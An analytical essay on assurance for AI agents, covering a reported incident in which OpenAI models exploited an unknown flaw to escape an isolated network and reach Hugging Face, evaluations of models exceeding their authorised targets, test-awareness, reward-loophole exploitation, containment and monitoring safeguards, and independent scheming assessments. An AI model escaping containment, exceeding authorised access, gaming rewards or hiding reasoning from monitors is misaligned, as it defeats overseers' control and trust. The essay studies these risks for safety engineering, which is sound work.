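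A correctly configured network would have stopped Claude in these runs, but the incident that prompted this review had a different cause. OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to escape a network that its owners believed to be closed, and they reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, but this is not a useful failure rate. Four of the six came from a single scenario, in which the fictional target shared its name with a real website, so the failures were clustered, like the detector's misses. The figure also doesn't measure how often a model would attack a real system after finding an open path to one, and a safety argument needs that rate. A lack of complaints would not have been very reassuring either, because the earliest incident was in April and neither of the two organisations that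 Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

### "Safe AI" and "safe use of AI"

These incidents bear on the dispute over whether engineers should try to make the model trustworthy or build systems that stay safe when it isn't. Bloomfield and Rushby take the second view and regard aligning opaque models as intractable. Developers train models to suppress harmful and useless outputs, but Bloomfield and Rushby expect this training to remain imperfect because a model has huge numbers of rare defects.

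Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore treat the model as an untrusted black box and check it from outside. They want several layers of defence, so that no single failure can cause an accident, and they want regulators to focus on the deployed system and its use. This approach is appealing because a check such as the limit on refunds holds for any model, including future ones.

The approach is harder to apply when nobody can write down what a correct output looks like. Bloomfield and Rushby concede this for general assistants that program, write letters or do research. They also expect many checks to need AI, and say that such a checker should be diverse from the system it monitors and demonstrably more reliable. Demonstrating this still requires component analysis of the checker, because an engineer has to measure the error rate of a learned model and show that it doesn't fail on the same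 inputs as the monitored system.

Developers rely more on evidence about the model. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra did so 0% of the time.

A difference that large is hard to dismiss, but it supports only limited conclusions. The evaluation compares the models themselves only if Astra also ran without the safeguards. If there were only 300 independent cases, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. The evaluation also tests for a kind of failure that OpenAI already knew about. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI's *Safety Systems* lists research on such differences between behaviour in safety evaluations and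 in production.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company combines alignment with other safeguards, and how the balance between them shifts as a model moves towards release. During training, when the model's alignment is less certain, OpenAI depends more on isolation and monitoring. As the model gains the wider access that makes it useful, OpenAI can no longer rely mainly on isolation, so alignment and controls in the surrounding system become more important.

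External monitoring can also depend on the model. OpenAI's monitors read a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, and they work better if that reasoning reveals any plan to cheat. The developer's training can affect how much the reasoning reveals, so this kind of monitoring isn't fully independent of it.

The two camps partly have different systems in mind. For the shop, Bloomfield and Rushby are largely right, because a few lines of conventional code can rule out the most expensive errors. But nobody can list all the actions that an agent with free use of a computer and the internet should not take, so its assurance case has to rely more on evidence of alignment, and that evidence is still limited. Deployers can give such an agent less access or make a more modest claim.

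Bloomfield and Rushby also wrote in 2025 that human-level AI was remote and that a focus on existential risks distracts from nearer ones. Their engineering argument doesn't depend on that forecast. But if models become more capable, external checks have to be stronger, as the escape from OpenAI's isolated environment showed.

### A safety case for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. OpenAI aspires to eventually turn this documentation into a full safety case, but admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

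According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines have three main parts:

- Alignment training: developers avoid rewarding a model for exploiting loopholes in its tasks, and review the training data for such loopholes. They track whether the model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which this blocks further progress.
- Containment: developers use versions of the model from the current run to attack its own isolated environment, so that they can find and close gaps.
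- Monitoring: a live system looks for misaligned actions, alerts someone on call and can pause the run automatically. The developer stores records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter later.

Together these cover the component and the system around it, but the linking argument is difficult. Suppose a model attempts something harmful in 1% of runs, containment fails for 1% of attempts and monitoring misses 1% of attempts. Multiplying these invented figures gives one undetected escape in a million runs. But a model that has learned to exploit loopholes in its tasks may also be better at finding gaps in its containment and avoiding detection. If containment fails for 10% of such attempts, and monitoring misses 20% of the ones that get through, the figure is 1 in 5,000, or 200 times higher. Testing containment with the current model, as OpenAI proposes, is a good way to measure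 the dependence between these failures, provided the model tries as hard in the test as it would in a real attempt.

By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and stronger requirements for evidence of alignment, and that it trained its frontier models without live internet access. The September guidelines cover only training by reinforcement learning, not OpenAI's own use of its models or their release, so the shop can't reuse such a safety case by adding a section on refunds.

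### Who holds the evidence

When one company makes the whole car, it can at least in principle get at all the evidence. With the shop's agent, two companies each hold part of it:

| Evidence | Holder | Why the other company needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, alignment tests and internal incidents | Developer | The shop has to judge how the model might misuse its tools |
| Harness and settings behind published scores | Developer | The shop has to know whether a score applies to its own agent |
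| Model version and dates of changes | Developer | The shop has to know which of its tests are still valid |
| Policies, permissions and tool logs | Shop | The developer may need them to reproduce a failure |
| Complaints and corrections by staff | Shop | They reveal failures that occur only in use |

Existing safety cases for advanced models do little to close this gap. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) leaves out downstream developers who build products on such models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers catastrophic or systemic risks from frontier models, so it doesn't cover an invented refund policy. The shop has to write that part of the argument, but it can't see much of the evidence about the model. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that developers give risk owners access to assurance evidence, as well as interfaces for adding their own checks.

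Independent assessors could supply some of the missing evidence. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements that OpenAI signed in November 2026 with four outside organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will test four claims: that training gave no incentive for this, that demanding tests don't bring it out, that it hasn't happened during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The last claim supports the second and third, because clean tests and a clean record of internal use would mean much less if a model could hide such reasoning.

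Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. Zvi, a commentator on AI, welcomes the arrangement but objects that it falls short of an earlier promise to give assessors the same access as employees. The shop could cite such a report in its assurance case, although the first assessments concern training and internal use, not products that other companies build.

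The shop can itself monitor changes to the model. Suppose the agent normally fails in 0.1% of test conversations, and the shop runs 300 new ones every night and investigates if three or more fail. Chance alone would trigger an investigation about once every nine months. If an update raised the failure rate to 2%, the first night's tests would catch it 94% of the time. A rise to 0.2% would take about six weeks to detect on average, so the method is useful mainly for detecting large changes. The judge should come from a different supplier, because otherwise a single update could change both the agent and the judge.

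The developer's claims about the model belong among the assumptions in the assurance case, each listed with the model version it applies to and the name of someone at the shop who checks that it still holds. If the developer won't commit to giving notice of changes, the shop can set refund limits low enough that it could bear the losses even with the worst possible model.
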